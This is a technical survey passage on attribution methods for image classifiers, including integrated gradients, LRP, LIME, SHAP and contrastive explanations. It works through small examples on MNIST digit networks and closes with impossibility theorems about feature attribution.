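Gradient times input assigns no credit to pixels acting together. *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2021) shows that the method is a first-order expansion relative to the black image, and so leaves out all interactions between pixels. In the stroke detector, neither pixel has any effect alone, so the output depends entirely on their interaction. Multiplying by the image also makes maps look sharper, but Smilkov and colleagues note that an edge in the image can then appear in the map when there is no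 edge in the gradient.

Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan and colleagues introduced, does give each pixel half. It starts from a baseline image $x'$ and moves in a straight line to the actual image $x$, collecting gradients along the way:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha.$$

With a black baseline, the images along the path are copies of the digit that brighten from black. In the two-pixel example, the path runs through the images $(\alpha, \alpha)$. Until $\alpha$ reaches one half, the total brightness is below 1, so the unit is off and the gradient is (0, 0). After that, the gradient is (1, 1). The average gradient over the path is (0.5, 0.5), and multiplying it by the change in brightness, which is 1 for both pixels, gives attributions of (0.5, 0.5). They add up to 1, as completeness requires.

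Completeness holds in general, and the proof is short. Let $g(\alpha)$ be the output at point $\alpha$ on the path. By the chain rule,

$$g'(\alpha) = \sum_i (x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i},$$

with the derivatives taken at that point. Integrating the left side from 0 to 1 gives $f(x) - f(x')$, and integrating the right side gives the sum of the attributions. The method also copes with saturation, because the path crosses the stretch where the function was still rising.

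A program approximates the integral with a sum over steps, each of which needs its own backward pass. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the total within 5 per cent of the correct value, and they recommend checking it. Too few steps can give an inaccurate total. With five evenly spaced steps in the two-pixel example, three fall after the unit switches on, so each pixel gets 0.6 and the total is 1.2.

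However, the straight line is only one possible path. If the first pixel brightens fully before the second starts, the first gets 0 and the second gets 1, and this attribution is also complete. Averaging over the two orders gives the Shapley values, 0.5 each, while blacking out one pixel at a time gives 1 each. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of such methods, notes that several sets of axioms single out the straight line, but each set fixes the type of method and path in advance.

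Noise also remains a problem, because the sum includes steps near the end of the path, where gradients can be large even though the output barely changes. Wang and colleagues list several repairs, including split integrated gradients, which stops summing once the output has nearly levelled off, and guided integrated gradients, which takes a path that first changes the pixels with the smallest gradients. They judge that visual noise persists despite all of these repairs.

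Gradient times input and integrated gradients with a black baseline would give the same result on a digit recogniser built from ReLUs, max pooling and weighted sums if it had no biases. Scaling the brightness of the image would then scale every value in the network by the same factor, so the gradient would be the same all along the path from black to the image. Any disagreement between the two methods on such a network therefore comes from its biases.

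### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) treats the output as a fixed quantity of "relevance" and distributes it backwards. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, require the total to stay the same from layer to layer. Each unit divides its relevance among its inputs in proportion to what they fed into it. In the common version called the ε-rule, input $i$ receives

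$$R_i = \sum_k \frac{a_i w_{ik}}{z_k + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(z_k)}\,R_k, \qquad z_k = \sum_h a_h w_{hk} + b_k,$$

where $a_i$ is the value of input $i$, $w_{ik}$ its weight into unit $k$ and $R_k$ the relevance of that unit. The small number ε prevents division by something close to zero. The procedure starts with the logit as the relevance of the output and repeats the step until it reaches the pixels.

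In the two-pixel example, $z$ is 1 and the relevance to distribute is 1. Each pixel contributed 1, so if ε is negligible, each receives 1/1 × 1 = 1. LRP therefore gives (1, 1), the same as gradient times input, and the bias receives the remaining −1.

The agreement is not a coincidence. Suppose the relevance of unit $k$ equals its value $a_k$ times the gradient of the logit with respect to $a_k$, which is true at the output by definition. With ε at zero, the rule becomes

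$$R_i = a_i \sum_k w_{ik}\,\frac{a_k}{z_k}\,\frac{\partial z_c}{\partial a_k}.$$

The ratio $a_k/z_k$ is 1 for a ReLU that is on, because $a_k = z_k$, and 0 for one that is off. These are the slopes of the ReLU, so the sum is the ordinary gradient with respect to $a_i$, and $R_i$ is again value times gradient. The same argument applies to every layer down to the pixels.

LRP reduces to gradient times input when the network's only nonlinearities are ReLUs, every layer uses the ε-rule with the bias in the denominator, and ε is negligible. This also holds with max pooling if the largest value in each block receives all the relevance. Ancona and colleagues prove this, and *A General Taylor Framework* has the same result. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) adds that gradient times input is the better way to compute LRP in this case, because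 it needs no division and so no arbitrary ε. For an ordinary convolutional digit network, the ε-rule therefore has no advantage over gradient times input.

With other nonlinearities the methods give different results, and LRP can do badly. The sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that many older networks used, has the value 0.5 at zero. For an input of 0.01, the ratio $a_k/z_k$ is about 50, although the slope there is 0.25. When Ancona and colleagues tried the ε-rule on MNIST networks with sigmoid units, the attributions were concentrated on a few pixels.

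LRP is a family of methods, and its results depend on which one is used. Bach and colleagues acknowledge that their constraints allow different solutions. If the bias is left out of the denominator in the two-pixel example, each pixel receives 1/2 and the total is correct. But Sundararajan and colleagues object that LRP can give different answers for two networks that compute the same function, and the variant without the bias does so here. Rewrite the detector with an extra unit $u = \max(0, x_1 + 1)$ and the output $\max(0, u + x_2 - 2)$. Brightness is never negative, so the output is the same as before. At (1, 1) the extra unit has the value 2 and receives two thirds of the relevance, all of which passes to the first pixel, so the attributions become (2/3, 1/3). Keeping the bias in the denominator gives (1, 1) for both versions, since gradients depend only on the function, but these attributions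 violate completeness because they sum to 2 while the output is 1.

DeepLIFT, a close relative of LRP, compares each unit's value with its value for a baseline image. In the two-pixel example, the unit's input rises from −1 to 1 and its output from 0 to 1, so the method uses the average slope of 1/2 and gives each pixel 0.5. Ancona and colleagues found that DeepLIFT approximates integrated gradients on most of the networks they tried, and it is faster because it needs only one backward pass instead of many.

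### Missing ink and the black baseline

A 3 differs from an 8 mainly in the two gaps on its left side. Filling them with ink would turn it into an 8. Integrated gradients with a black baseline cannot show this, just as the linear classifier's attributions could not reflect the gap in an open 4. The formula multiplies each pixel's averaged gradient by $x_i - x'_i$, so every black pixel gets exactly zero, however strongly the network depends on its being black. Gradient times input and the ε-rule also give black pixels zero, because both multiply by $x_i$. The plain gradient, however, can show that ink in the gaps would lower the score.

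A crude score for a 3 is $f = s - g$, where $s$ is the brightness of the strokes on the right and $g$ is the brightness of the gaps on the left. A 3 has $s = 1$ and $g = 0$. With a black baseline, the strokes get 1 and the gaps get 0. With an 8 as the baseline, where $s$ and $g$ are both 1, the strokes get 0 and the gaps get 1. Both results are complete, since each sums to 1, the difference in score between the 3 and the baseline. Checking the total therefore would not reveal that the first result leaves out the gaps and the second leaves out the strokes.

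Both results are calculated correctly. The ink accounts for the whole difference between a 3 and a blank image, and the gaps account for the whole difference between a 3 and an 8. But someone who wants to know why the network read a 3 usually has the comparison with an 8 in mind, while the standard setting compares the 3 with a blank image.

Sundararajan and colleagues chose a black image because they wanted a baseline with a score near zero and no signal in it. Black is a fair candidate for photographs of objects. It is less suitable for digits, where black is also the colour of the background and carries information. It also cannot be neutral for all ten digits, because softmax gives at least one of them a probability of 10 per cent or more even for a blank image.

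The scale used for pixel values can determine whether integrated gradients assigns any attribution to the background, and this is easy to overlook. Ancona and colleagues scaled their MNIST images from −1 for background to 1 for ink and used a baseline of zero, which is mid-grey on that scale. Background pixels therefore differed from the baseline as much as ink did, and integrated gradients gave high attributions to the empty centre of a 0. On the more usual scale from 0 to 1, background pixels would have equalled the baseline and received no attribution.

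Researchers have proposed several replacements for the black image, and Wang and colleagues review most of them. All the replacements allow a black pixel to receive credit, but each has a drawback.

| Remedy | What the image is compared with | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Black and white baselines | An all-black and an all-white image, with the two maps averaged | Twice the computation, and an all-white image resembles no digit |
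| Expected gradients | Many images drawn from a collection such as the training set | The map depends on the collection and on the random draw |
| Blur integrated gradients | Ever more blurred copies of the image, ending in uniform grey | The user cannot choose a comparison, such as 3 against 8 |
| Adversarial gradient integration | Altered copies that the network assigns to other classes | A separate search for each class, and the map depends on which classes are drawn |
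| Boundary-based integrated gradients | The nearest altered copy that changes the network's answer | A difficult search, and the changed pixels may look like noise |

Expected gradients seems the most natural choice for digits. It averages integrated gradients over baselines $x'$ from a distribution $D$:

$$\mathrm{EG}_i(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim D,\;\alpha \sim U(0,1)}\left[(x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\right].$$

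For the crude score above, the gaps receive credit equal to their average brightness in the collection. A black pixel where many digits have ink can get a lot of credit, while one in the outer margin, where hardly any do, gets almost none. But the straight line from another digit to the 3 passes through blends of the two, such as a faint 5 under a faint 3. The network wasn't trained on images like that, so its gradients there may be a poor guide to how it classifies real digits. The path from the black baseline at least passes through recognisable 3s.

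The two remedies that use altered copies conflict with advice from Sundararajan and colleagues, who warned against adversarial baselines because the map may then show features of the baseline instead of the image. For a 3, the nearest image that the network calls an 8 may be the same 3 with faint changes all over, rather than a 3 with its gaps filled in, and the map would highlight those faint changes. Such a map is arguably faithful if those changes really are what would flip the decision, but it would be useless to a person who wants to know about the gaps.

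### Current use, and changes for vision transformers

Most of these methods are about a decade old and still in use. Arrighi and colleagues call Grad-CAM the most used tool for convolutional networks that process images, and say that LRP and DeepLIFT are widely adopted. They chose Grad-CAM for their experiments because pixel-level maps tend to react to edges and fine texture whether or not these are meaningful. In *Learn to Rank*, Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026) also list gradients, Grad-CAM, LRP and integrated gradients among the established approaches, and mention SmoothGrad-style averaging and guided backpropagation as attempts to deal with noise. They say the whole group is fast and closely connected to the network's own calculations, but make the same criticism about edges.

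The networks have changed most. A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches and combines information from them through attention, using weights that the network recalculates for each image. It lacks the final convolutional layer that Grad-CAM was designed for. Attention also multiplies two quantities that both depend on the image, and the rules above handle products poorly. For $x_1 x_2$ at (1, 1), gradient times input gives (1, 1), which again adds up to 2 when the output is 1, and this time there is no bias to account for the difference. Ancona and colleagues showed that DeepLIFT does not satisfy completeness on products either. Integrated gradients still gives each input 0.5 and needs no modification.

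Schinagl and colleagues describe the main adaptations for transformers. Attention rollout multiplies the attention weights of successive layers to estimate how much each patch contributed to the result. It doesn't use the gradient of any logit, so it produces the same map for every class. Transformer Attribution extends LRP with new rules for attention layers and also uses gradients. LeGrad takes the gradient with respect to the attention scores, and Transition Attention combines accumulated attention with integrated gradients. These methods work only on transformers, and they may understate information that reaches the output by routes other than attention.

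Attention weights connect whole patches, so a map built from them has one value per patch. A standard vision transformer with patches of 16 by 16 pixels divides a 224 by 224 photograph into a 14 by 14 grid, which gives the map the same resolution as Grad-CAM on VGG-16. Schinagl and colleagues train a second network to produce finer maps, which can be adjusted with a few optional backward passes through the classifier. The most accurate MNIST recognisers are convolutional, so the original versions of these methods still apply to them, with the same weaknesses.

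## Explanations found by changing the image or by comparing it with others

Gradient methods need access to a network's weights, and they fail if the output does not change smoothly. Most of the methods in this section avoid both problems by running the network on altered copies of the image and recording the outputs. They therefore also work on an ensemble that classifies by majority vote. However, they have to run the network many times. The altered copies are also often unlike anything in the training data, so the network's outputs for them may reveal little about how it classifies ordinary digits.

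### Covering part of the image

Occlusion covers the regions of an image one at a time to measure how much the output depends on each. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, slid a grey square across photographs and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. They wanted to know whether a network recognises an object or relies on its surroundings. In a picture of a Pomeranian with a ball, the probability of "pomeranian" dropped sharply when the square covered the dog's face, and the network's answer became "tennis ball".

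Occlusion takes one evaluation of the classifier per position, plus one for the unaltered image. On a 28 by 28 digit, a 4 by 4 square moved one pixel at a time has 25 × 25 = 625 positions, and a single blacked-out pixel has 784.

The stroke detector from the previous section, $\max(0, x_1 + x_2 - 1)$, outputs 1 for the image (1, 1). Blacking out either pixel reduces the output to 0, so occlusion gives each pixel a score of 1, and the scores add up to twice the output. With $\max(x_1, x_2)$, either pixel alone is enough for an output of 1, so blacking out one changes nothing and both get 0. A thick pen stroke can behave like this, because the neighbours of a missing pixel still show where the stroke runs. Blacking out a larger square would cover the whole width of the stroke, but it gives a coarser map.

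The colour of the square also matters. A black square, like a black baseline, assigns no importance to the open top of a 4, because that area is already black. A grey square adds faint ink across the gap and may push the answer towards 9. *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) describes a variant that fills the square with random pixel values, which looks even less like handwriting. Occlusion cannot show whether a drop in probability comes from the missing stroke or from the strangeness of the image.

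### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, hide many regions at once, in random combinations, and summarise the results with a linear formula. Their method, LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), estimates how much each region adds to the probability of a class for images similar to the one in question. It works as follows:

1. A segmentation algorithm divides the image into patches of similar neighbouring pixels. *GLIME* (2023) gives Quickshift as an example of such an algorithm.
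2. The program makes many copies of the image and greys out a random selection of segments in each.
3. The network classifies every copy, and the program records the probability of the chosen class.
4. The program finds the linear formula that best predicts these probabilities from the list of visible segments, giving more weight to copies that are closer to the original.

In symbols, the last step minimises

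$$\sum_{z'} \pi(z')\,\big(f(z) - w \cdot z'\big)^2, \qquad \pi(z') = \exp\!\big(-D^2/\sigma^2\big),$$

where $z'$ lists the segments as visible (1) or hidden (0), $z$ is the resulting image, and $D$ is its distance from the original. The coefficient $w_i$ is the attribution for segment $i$. To keep the explanation short, the program first picks a few segments, ten in one example with a photograph, and fits coefficients only for those.

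The width $\sigma$ has a large effect on the result. Treat the two pixels of the stroke detector as segments that turn black when hidden, and let the squared distance be the number of hidden pixels. If a copy with one hidden pixel has weight $q$, a copy with two has weight $q^2$, and a linear fit with a constant term gives each pixel

$$w_1 = w_2 = \frac{1}{1+q}.$$

When all copies count equally, $q$ is 1 and each pixel gets 0.5, but when only the closest copies count, $q$ is near 0 and each pixel gets almost 1, as with occlusion. The network does not determine which of these is right.

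How the copies are drawn matters too. Ribeiro and colleagues first draw the number of segments to keep, and then the segments. *GLIME* instead describes every combination of segments as equally likely. Under that scheme, a typical copy of an image with 50 segments has about 25 hidden, and copies with fewer than ten hidden almost never occur, so the sample is hardly local.

Ribeiro and colleagues needed about ten minutes to explain how Inception, a large Google network, classified one photograph. Using 5,000 copies, they explained a much simpler kind of classifier in under three seconds on a laptop. They acknowledge that a linear formula may fit badly where the network is strongly nonlinear, and suggest reporting how well it fits. In the two-pixel example with equal weights, the fitted formula gives 0.75 for the original image, but the true output is 1.

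Digits don't divide well into segments. When Dhurandhar, Chen and colleagues (2018) tried LIME on MNIST in *Explanations based on the Missing*, it marked most of the ink as relevant because each segment contained so much of the digit. Making every pixel its own segment avoids this but requires many more altered copies of the image.

Botari, Hvilshøj and colleagues (2020), in *MeLIME*, object that LIME may fit its formula to images far from anything the network learned from. They replace the masked copies with realistic variations on the original. A variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and redraws it from the list, can produce these variations. Small changes to the numbers produce slightly different digits. However, realistic variations make it harder to tell which pixels in a stroke the network uses, because those pixels tend to appear and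 disappear together. Random masks separate the pixels but produce strange images.

### Shapley values and SHAP

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its members. For an image, imagine starting with every pixel hidden and revealing them one by one in a random order. Each pixel gets credit for the change in output when it appears, and its Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders:

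$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\big[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\big].$$

Here $F$ is the set of all pixels, and $f(S)$ is the output when only the pixels in $S$ are visible.

In the stroke detector, adding the first pixel changes nothing and adding the second raises the output from 0 to 1. Each pixel comes second in half the orders, so its Shapley value is 0.5. Occlusion gives each pixel 1 because it only measures the effect of adding that pixel last. The output depends on both pixels being bright together, and occlusion counts this joint effect once for each pixel, while Shapley values divide it between them. If a unit needed ten bright pixels, occlusion would give each the full output and Shapley values would give each a tenth.

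The Shapley values for $\max(x_1, x_2)$ are also 0.5 each, so they cannot distinguish a unit that needs both pixels from one for which either pixel is enough.

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, a set of methods for estimating Shapley values, and proved that no other additive attributions have a certain set of desirable properties, including completeness. An exact calculation for a digit would need the output for all $2^{784}$ sets of pixels, or about $10^{236}$ evaluations, so the estimates rely on sampling. The most direct approach is to draw random orders of the pixels. Each order takes 785 evaluations and gives a rough value for every pixel, and averaging over many orders reduces the error.

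Kernel SHAP usually needs fewer evaluations for the same accuracy. It fits a linear formula to masked copies, as LIME does, but it replaces LIME's weights with

$$\pi(s) = \frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{s}\,s\,(M-s)},$$

where $M$ is the number of pixels and $s$ the number that are visible. Lundberg and Lee proved that with these weights, fitting all possible masks gives exactly the Shapley values. The weight is infinite when $s$ is 0 or $M$, which forces the formula to match the output for the fully hidden image and for the intact one. In the two-pixel example, the attributions must therefore add up to 1. The only other masks leave one pixel visible, and both give an output of 0. The best fit to these two zeros with a total of 1 is 0.5 each.

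In practice, as *Improving KernelSHAP* (2020) explains, the program draws a sample of masks according to these weights and fits the formula to the sample. *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling* (2024) describes two ways to make the sample more informative. The program can pair each mask with its opposite, which hides the pixels that the first leaves visible, and it can use every mask of a given size when there are few enough of them. A digit has only 1,568 masks with a single pixel visible or a single pixel hidden, but 613,872 with two visible or two hidden. Lundberg and Lee used 50,000 samples to explain an MNIST network's output for one digit, or about 64 per pixel.

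*Shapley Values* (2025) shows that if the pixels' effects on the network's output add up, the sampled estimate is exact once there are enough different masks to determine the fit. The sampling error therefore comes from interactions between pixels, which also make deep networks hard to explain.

The formula also does not define "hidden". Lundberg and Lee define $f(S)$ as the average output over all images that share the visible pixels. This would keep the images realistic, but calculating it would require a good model of what digits look like. They simplify by treating pixels as independent, so the program can fill the hidden ones with values from other training images or with the averages of those values. If the left half of a 3 is visible and the rest comes from a 7, the network classifies a collage of the two digits. The problem is particularly severe for masks that leave only a few pixels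 visible, because almost the whole image is then filler and Kernel SHAP gives each of those masks a high weight.

### Pixels that are enough on their own

Carter and colleagues look for sufficient input subsets, which are small sets of pixels that are each enough for the classifier to make its decision when every other pixel is set to its average value in the dataset. They applied this method to a convolutional network with 99.1 per cent test accuracy on MNIST, and counted a set as sufficient if the network gave the chosen digit a probability of at least 0.7. Attributions, by contrast, spread the credit for a decision over the whole image.

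There are too many sets of pixels to try them all, so the search works backwards from the whole image. At each step it masks the pixel whose removal lowers the probability least, until none are left. It then restores pixels in reverse order, starting with the last one masked, until the probability reaches 0.7. The search masks every pixel before restoring any because the probability can fall below 0.7 and recover later. For one image of a 9, stopping at the first drop below 0.7 would have produced a needlessly large set. After finding a set, the program masks it and repeats the search on the remaining pixels, stopping when those left are no longer enough for the decision.

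The first search on a digit takes 784 + 783 + … + 1 = 307,720 evaluations, about six times as many as Lundberg and Lee used per digit. A graphics processor can run all the evaluations within a step at once, leaving 784 steps to run in sequence.

Unlike Shapley values, these sets distinguish the stroke detector from $\max(x_1, x_2)$. With black as the mask, the stroke detector has one sufficient set, containing both pixels, while $\max(x_1, x_2)$ has two sets of one pixel each.

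Carter and colleagues also used the sets to compare a convolutional network with an about equally accurate network without convolutions. For confidently recognised 4s, the convolutional network mostly relied on short connected strokes covering a small part of the digit, while the other network relied on pixels scattered over the whole shape. A set that was enough for one network was usually not enough for the other. Carter and colleagues infer that the convolutional network is more likely to mistake other written characters for 4s if they share a few strokes with them. They also altered a 9 so that the network confidently read it as a 4. The changes were hard to see, but the sufficient sets of the altered image contained patterns typical of 4s.

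Carter and colleagues describe the method as entirely faithful. The network does give the stated probability for the masked image, but this doesn't show that its classification of the original image depended on those pixels. A few pen marks on a blurry average background are unlike any training image. The search also resembles the evolutionary algorithm that produced the fooling images, since both look for unnatural images that the network classifies with confidence. A sufficient set may therefore reveal a weakness of the network that played no part in how it classified the original digit. A set that is sufficient on an average background is also not guaranteed to be sufficient on any other.

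*Learning to Explain* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2018) reduces the computation by training a second network, the selector, to choose the parts of an image that carry the most information about the classifier's output. The selector is trained together with a third network, which predicts that output from the selected parts alone.

Chen and colleagues tested the method on a classifier that separates 3s from 8s with 99.7 per cent accuracy. They divided each image into 49 patches of 4 by 4 pixels, and the selector chose four of them. With everything else blacked out, the classifier gave the same answer as for the full image in 95.8 per cent of the test images, a share they call the post-hoc accuracy. This is impressive because the four patches contain only 8 per cent of the pixels, although always answering "8" would have matched the classifier's full-image answer about half the time.

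Once the selector is trained, an explanation takes one pass through it and no evaluations of the classifier, though training needs the classifier's output for each of the 11,982 training images. The selector learns from ordinary digits, so its choices may be poor for unusual ones. Another problem is that the unselected patches are blacked out, so a blank patch looks the same whether the selector chose it or not. This matters for a 3, where the blank patches on the left are the ones that rule out an 8. The selector could even choose four blank patches for every 3, and the predictor would learn that an empty image means "3". The post-hoc accuracy guards against this to some extent, because it uses the original classifier, which was not trained with the selector.

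### Ink that must be present and ink that must be absent

Dhurandhar and colleagues deal with gaps directly, using contrastive explanations that have two parts. The pertinent positive is a small portion of the existing ink that is enough for the network to give the same answer. The pertinent negative is a small amount of ink that must be absent, because adding it would change the answer. For one 3, the pertinent negative was a short horizontal line at the top that would have turned it into a 5, and for a 4, it was a line across the top that would have made it a 9.

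To find a pertinent negative for an image $x$ that the network reads as digit $t$, a program looks for added ink $\delta$ that minimises

$$c\,\max\!\Big\{z_t(x+\delta) - \max_{i \neq t} z_i(x+\delta),\; -\kappa\Big\} + \beta\|\delta\|_1 + \|\delta\|_2^2 + \gamma\,\|x+\delta - \mathrm{AE}(x+\delta)\|_2^2.$$

The first term rewards new ink that raises the logit of another digit above that of $t$, up to a margin of $\kappa$. The next two terms keep the amount of new ink small and confine it to few pixels. In the last term, AE is an autoencoder trained on digits. It reproduces ordinary digits well and strange images badly, so the term penalises results that do not look like handwriting. A similar formula finds the pertinent positive, with $\delta$ limited to ink already in the image.

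Unlike the other methods here that alter images, this search needs access to the weights, because it follows gradients. Dhurandhar and colleagues ran 1,000 steps for each of nine values of $c$, which makes 9,000 forward and backward passes for each of the explanation's two parts, or 18,000 in total.

They tested the method on an MNIST network with 99.4 per cent accuracy. Every pertinent positive kept the network's answer and every pertinent negative changed it. This is weak evidence for the explanations, because the method searches for exactly those outcomes. The evidence would be stronger if the network also changed its answer when a person drew a similar line by hand.

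The autoencoder makes the explanations easier to read, but possibly less faithful. For one image of a 2, the pertinent positive was a small part of the tail without the autoencoder, but a thicker tail and much of the curve with it. The small part was already enough for the network to recognise a 2, and the autoencoder added the rest because it favours images that look like digits. The autoencoder is easier to justify for pertinent negatives, because without it the search might find a faint adversarial pattern that changes the network's answer but gives a person no information about gaps or strokes.

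### Similar digits from the training set

Another way to explain an answer is to show training images that the network processes in a similar way. Keane and Kenny (2019), in *The Twin-System Approach as One Generic Solution for XAI*, pair the network with a nearest-neighbour search over its training data. In one case, the network misclassified a 6 as a 0. The search returned training images labelled 0 that looked like cursive 6s, which made the mistake easier to understand.

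The result depends on how the search measures similarity. Comparing raw pixels would ignore the network altogether. Many methods compare activations, the values that the network's units produce for each image. *Twin-Systems to Explain Artificial Neural Networks using Case-Based Reasoning* (2019) compares contributions instead. In the final layer, the contribution of unit $i$ to class $c$ is

$$c_i = a_i\,w_{i,c},$$

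where $a_i$ is the unit's activation and $w_{i,c}$ its weight for that class. If a unit has no weight for the digit 0, two images can differ greatly in that unit and still count as similar when the network's answer is 0. Keane, Kenny and colleagues (2021), in *Twin Systems for DeepCBR*, say that this tends to find neighbours to which the network gives the same label, and for similar reasons.

The program runs the network once on each of the 60,000 training images and stores the results. Each new explanation then takes one evaluation and a search through the stored results. The network processes only real images, so strange masks are not a problem. But the search always returns something, even for an image unlike any digit. For a fooling image that the network classifies as a 7, it would probably return ordinary 7s that look nothing like the image. That would at least warn the viewer that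 the network measures similarity differently from a person.

Keane and colleagues also describe explanations that use artificial digits. For an 8 that the network misread as a 3, they show an altered version that it would have read as an 8. For a correctly classified 9, they show how much the digit could change and still be a 9.

*Twin-Systems to Explain Artificial Neural Networks using Case-Based Reasoning* describes its approach as closer to justifying an answer than to showing how the network reached it. This seems right, since the viewer still has to work out what the retrieved digits have in common with the new one. People may also find the examples too convincing. In *Play MNIST For Me!*, Ford, Kenny and Keane (2020) found that participants rated a network's errors as more correct when they saw such examples.

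Keane and Kenny attribute the misreading of the 6 to the odd-looking 0s in the training data. The neighbours show only that the trained network treats these images alike, and the network might have made the same mistake without having seen those 0s. Testing this would require removing them from the training set, retraining the network several times, and checking whether it still reads the 6 as a 0.

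## What can be proved about attributions

Testing an explanation method on a trained network shows how well it works on that network. A proof can cover a whole family of methods and every network of a certain kind, though some of those networks may be ones nobody would train. Researchers have proved that popular attributions cannot answer certain questions about a network, and have also built explanations that each come with a proof.

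### Complete attributions and small changes

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022), by Blair Bilodeau and colleagues, contains the best-known negative result. It applies to methods that satisfy completeness and linearity, such as integrated gradients and SHAP. Linearity means that when two models are added together, their attributions add too. So if a model is a sum of functions that each use one pixel, each pixel gets the credit for its own function.

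An image with a single pixel shows the problem. Let the baseline be 0 and the actual brightness 1. One model is simply $f(x) = x$. The other rises to 1.5 at $x = 0.75$ and then falls to 1 at $x = 1$:

$$g(x) = 2\max(0, x) - 4\max(0, x - 0.75).$$

Both models output 0 for the baseline and 1 for the image, so any complete method gives the pixel an attribution of 1 in both. But the slopes at the image are +1 and −2. Dimming the pixel to 0.9 lowers the output of $f$ to 0.9 and raises the output of $g$ to 1.2. Someone who knows only the attribution cannot tell which will happen. (Brightness must be able to go above 1 here, because the theorem assumes that the image and the baseline both lie strictly inside the allowed range.)

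The theorem extends this to any number of pixels and to any yes-or-no question about how the model behaves near the image, such as whether brightening a certain pixel slightly would raise the logit. Suppose a person answers by applying some rule to the attributions. The rule's sensitivity is its lowest probability of answering "yes" among all models for which "yes" is correct, and its specificity is its lowest probability of answering "no" among those for which "no" is correct. If the class of models is rich enough, then for every rule

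$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}.$$

A person who ignores the attributions and answers "yes" with probability $p$ has sensitivity $p$ and specificity $1 - p$, which is already as good as the theorem allows.

The proof builds two models with the same attributions and opposite behaviour. It starts with a model for which the correct answer is "yes" and adds a function of each pixel that changes the model's slope near the image but has the same value at the image as at the baseline. In the one-pixel example, this function is $g - f$, which is zero at both 0 and 1. By completeness and linearity, these additions leave every attribution unchanged, but they can turn the correct answer into "no". The rule receives identical attributions for the two models, so it outputs "yes" with the same probability $q$ for both. Its sensitivity is therefore at most $q$ and its specificity at most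 $1 - q$. The class of models only has to contain the altered model. Neural networks easily meet this condition, and two ReLUs are enough to build $g$.

Bilodeau and colleagues' proof concerns the worst case. For some models in the class, complete and linear attributions can do no better than guessing. Only experiments could show how often trained digit networks behave like $g$.

A complete attribution is arguably not meant to describe small changes. In the one-pixel example, it correctly gives the effect of turning the pixel fully black, for both $f$ and $g$. But people who see a red pixel on a heat map often assume that a little more ink there would help. With more than one pixel, even the effect of turning one of them fully black may differ from its attribution, as it did for the stroke detector.

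The plain gradient is not complete, so the theorem does not apply to it. Its value for $g$ is −2, which is correct for tiny changes, and Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient succeeds on sufficiently local questions. For larger changes it can be badly wrong. If the pixel is dimmed to 0.4, the gradient predicts an output of 2.2, but the true output is 0.8.

The theorem also does not rule out simple tests. Anyone who wants to know whether dimming the pixel to 0.9 raises the score can dim it and run the network again. Another such test is to close the gap in an open 4 and compare the logits for 4 and 9. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that repeated queries of this kind work once the question is precise, and they recommend defining the task first. But the person has to know what to ask. Even if a saliency map is unreliable for answering such questions, it may still suggest good guesses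 to test.

Fokkema and colleagues (2023) prove a related result about attributions meant to show how to change the model's answer. No single method can always point towards a change that works and also be robust, meaning that a small change to the input never causes a large change in the attributions. Suppose the model's answer changes if a pixel is darker than 0.3 or brighter than 0.7, and the pixel may move by at most 0.25. At 0.4 only dimming works, so the attribution must be negative. At 0.6 only brightening works, so it must be positive. A robust attribution cannot jump from negative to positive, so it must be zero somewhere in between, where it recommends no change although at least one would work. Fokkema and colleagues give counterexamples for LIME, SHAP, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad. They also discuss giving several attributions instead of one as a way around the problem.

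When features tend to vary together, as neighbouring pixels in a pen stroke do, two equally accurate networks may rely on different ones. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of such features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. "Complete" here means that the ranking covers all the features, not that the attributions add up. The proof checker Lean has verified the four-line core of the proof. The result doesn't matter for explaining one fixed network, because the explanation need not suit any other network. It matters more for finding out which pixels are important for reading 7s in general.

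### Shapley values for irrelevant features

Most earlier complaints about Shapley values were about the sampling and shortcuts that programs use to estimate them. In *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), Xuanxiang Huang and Joao Marques-Silva show that even the exact values can put features in the wrong order of importance.

The objection depends on a definition of relevance from logic. A set of features is sufficient for a decision if keeping their values unchanged guarantees the same decision, whatever values the other features take. A sufficient set is minimal if removing any feature would make it insufficient. A feature is relevant to the decision if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set, and irrelevant otherwise.

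Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, give a small decision tree as an example. If its inputs are treated as four pixels, each dark or lit, the tree outputs 1 when pixel 1 is dark and exactly one of the other three is lit. For a blank image, with all four pixels dark, it outputs 0. Keeping pixels 2, 3 and 4 dark guarantees this output whether pixel 1 is dark or lit, and no other minimal set of pixels does, so pixel 1 is irrelevant. Yet its Shapley value is 0.1719, which is larger in magnitude than the −0.1198 given to each of the three relevant pixels.

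This happens because Shapley values average the output over all settings of the hidden pixels. With every pixel hidden, the average is 3/16. Revealing that pixel 1 is dark doubles it to 3/8, because the output can be 1 only when pixel 1 is dark. Pixel 1 therefore gets credit, even though the values of the other three pixels rule out an output of 1.

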